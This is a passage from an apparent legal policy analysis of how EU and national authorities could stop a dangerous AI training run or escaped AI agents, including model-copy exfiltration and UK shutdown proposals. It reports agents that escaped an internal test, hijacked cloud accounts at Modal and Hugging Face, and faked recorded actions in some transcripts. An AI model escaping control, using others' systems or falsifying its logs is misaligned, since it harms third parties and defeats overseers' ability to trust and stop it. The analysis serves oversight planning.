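The reason is that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 left this exclusion in place. The exclusion also helps a national government in version B. If the Act does not apply to the training run, the company can hardly claim that the Act prevents a national authority from stopping the run.

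#### National authorities

In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur became the main authority for AI systems on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The implementing statute, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), applies to AI systems and leaves some sectors to other regulators. The Bundesnetzagentur can also act as load distributor in an electricity crisis, but it may not enforce AI law by cutting off a company's electricity.

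Italy gave the corresponding role to its National Cybersecurity Agency in 2025, and Spain has had an AI agency, AESIA, since 2023. A national authority that finds a dangerous system in breach of the Act can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can provisionally restrict or prohibit the system if the operator does not do enough (European Commission, *Article 79*). Other member states and the Commission can object, and if the Commission finds the measure unjustified, the authority must withdraw it (European Commission, *Article 81*).

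These powers probably do not cover the agents in version A. Since July 2026 the AI Office has had exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The office's exclusive responsibility covers only obligations under the AI Act, so the police can still act against a break-in.

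#### The Commission and its AI Office

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), it may request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

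The Commission says it prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues and may use formal powers if these are not enough (European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Christoph doubts that the AI Office has enough staff, and cites a recommendation that it should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The answer for version B is somewhat uncertain. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office may learn about a training run before it ends. The Office could then question the company and ask for safeguards. But a model that has never been on the market cannot be withdrawn from it, and the company would rely on Article 2(8) against any request to stop training. The Commission would have more influence if the company already sold an earlier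 model in the EU.

The AI Office has stronger powers over the systems for which it is exclusively responsible. Its officials can enter business premises and seal them for as long as an inspection requires. The Office can also order the operator to comply with the Act and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of 10 billion euros, that is about 1.4 million euros a day, less than half the assumed daily cost of halting the test-case project. Such a company might keep the project running and pay the penalties, although it would also risk a separate fine.

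In version A, these powers apply if the company was using the agents in its business. If they had escaped from an internal test, as in July, the company would argue that the exclusion for testing still applied. The Act does cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is doubtful whether an accidental escape counts as one. Officials could spend days on this question while the agents kept operating, so the police should act first.

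### Why a lawful halt can still fail

#### Computation elsewhere

An order to seal a German data centre does not stop the company from renting machines in another country. If the company is German, the authority can also forbid it to run the dangerous agents anywhere, and can threaten penalty payments if it does. A foreign parent company is harder to reach, and authorities abroad do not automatically enforce a German police order.

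Agents can also use machines that belong to somebody else. In July they took over a customer's application at the cloud provider Modal and used it to relay requests and run code. They sent commands to Hugging Face's machines through a public dataset on its site, and stored files in a third company's user account. An authority should therefore have contacts at hosting companies and separate orders ready for them.

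#### Copies of the model

The company can copy its model before training ends, because developers regularly save unfinished versions. A connection of ten gigabits per second can send a two-terabyte version abroad in under half an hour. None of the orders in the table is likely to take effect that quickly.

Officials should therefore cut the site's outbound connections before they hand the company the order. This also weighs against holding a hearing first, at least if there is evidence that somebody may move the files. In version B, a court might accept an immediate disconnection followed by a hearing on the halt itself.

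The order should require a list of every saved version, the location of each copy and everyone who has had access to it. OpenAI had full access to its own systems but did not find the last running version until 29 July. It then moved the affected versions into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. Outside officials would need help from the company's engineers to do the same, so an order that sends all the staff home would be a mistake.

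#### Other tenants

Cutting power to the whole building is simple but may be disproportionate, because another tenant could be storing a hospital's patient records there. The landlord normally knows which rooms, circuits and network connections each customer has, so officials should ask for this information and disconnect only the company. This is harder if the company rents virtual machines spread across shared servers, because then only the cloud provider can identify and stop them.

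Disconnecting the network first also avoids a sudden power cut, which would erase the machines' working memory and any evidence there of where the agents have gone. Even complete records can be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked some of the recorded actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, although all the faking they saw was small in scale. An authority should therefore compare the company's logs with records from the victims and network operators before it tells a court that the danger is over.

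### Proposals for an AI shutdown power

Very little published writing applies emergency law to AI projects, and none seems to apply the German, Spanish or Italian powers to them. The clearest proposal comes from Britain, where members of parliament have suggested an emergency power to shut down data centres. According to Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal "kill switch" for rogue AI systems*, the Secretary of State would hold the power, and it would cover both deliberate misuse and AI systems that cause harm on their own.

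Under the rules TechRound describes, data centres would need technical systems that let them obey a shutdown order, and would have to take part in emergency exercises. Operators would receive notice where possible and could challenge an order in the High Court. After an incident, they would need monitoring and other safeguards before restarting.

The technical duties may be the most useful part for Germany, Spain and Italy. All three governments can already stop a company whose agents are attacking hospitals, but an official with a valid order may find that nobody on site knows which machines to disconnect. TechRound warns that such duties could burden young companies. Parliament could limit that burden by applying the duties only to large data centres, which would still include the 100-megawatt site in the test case.
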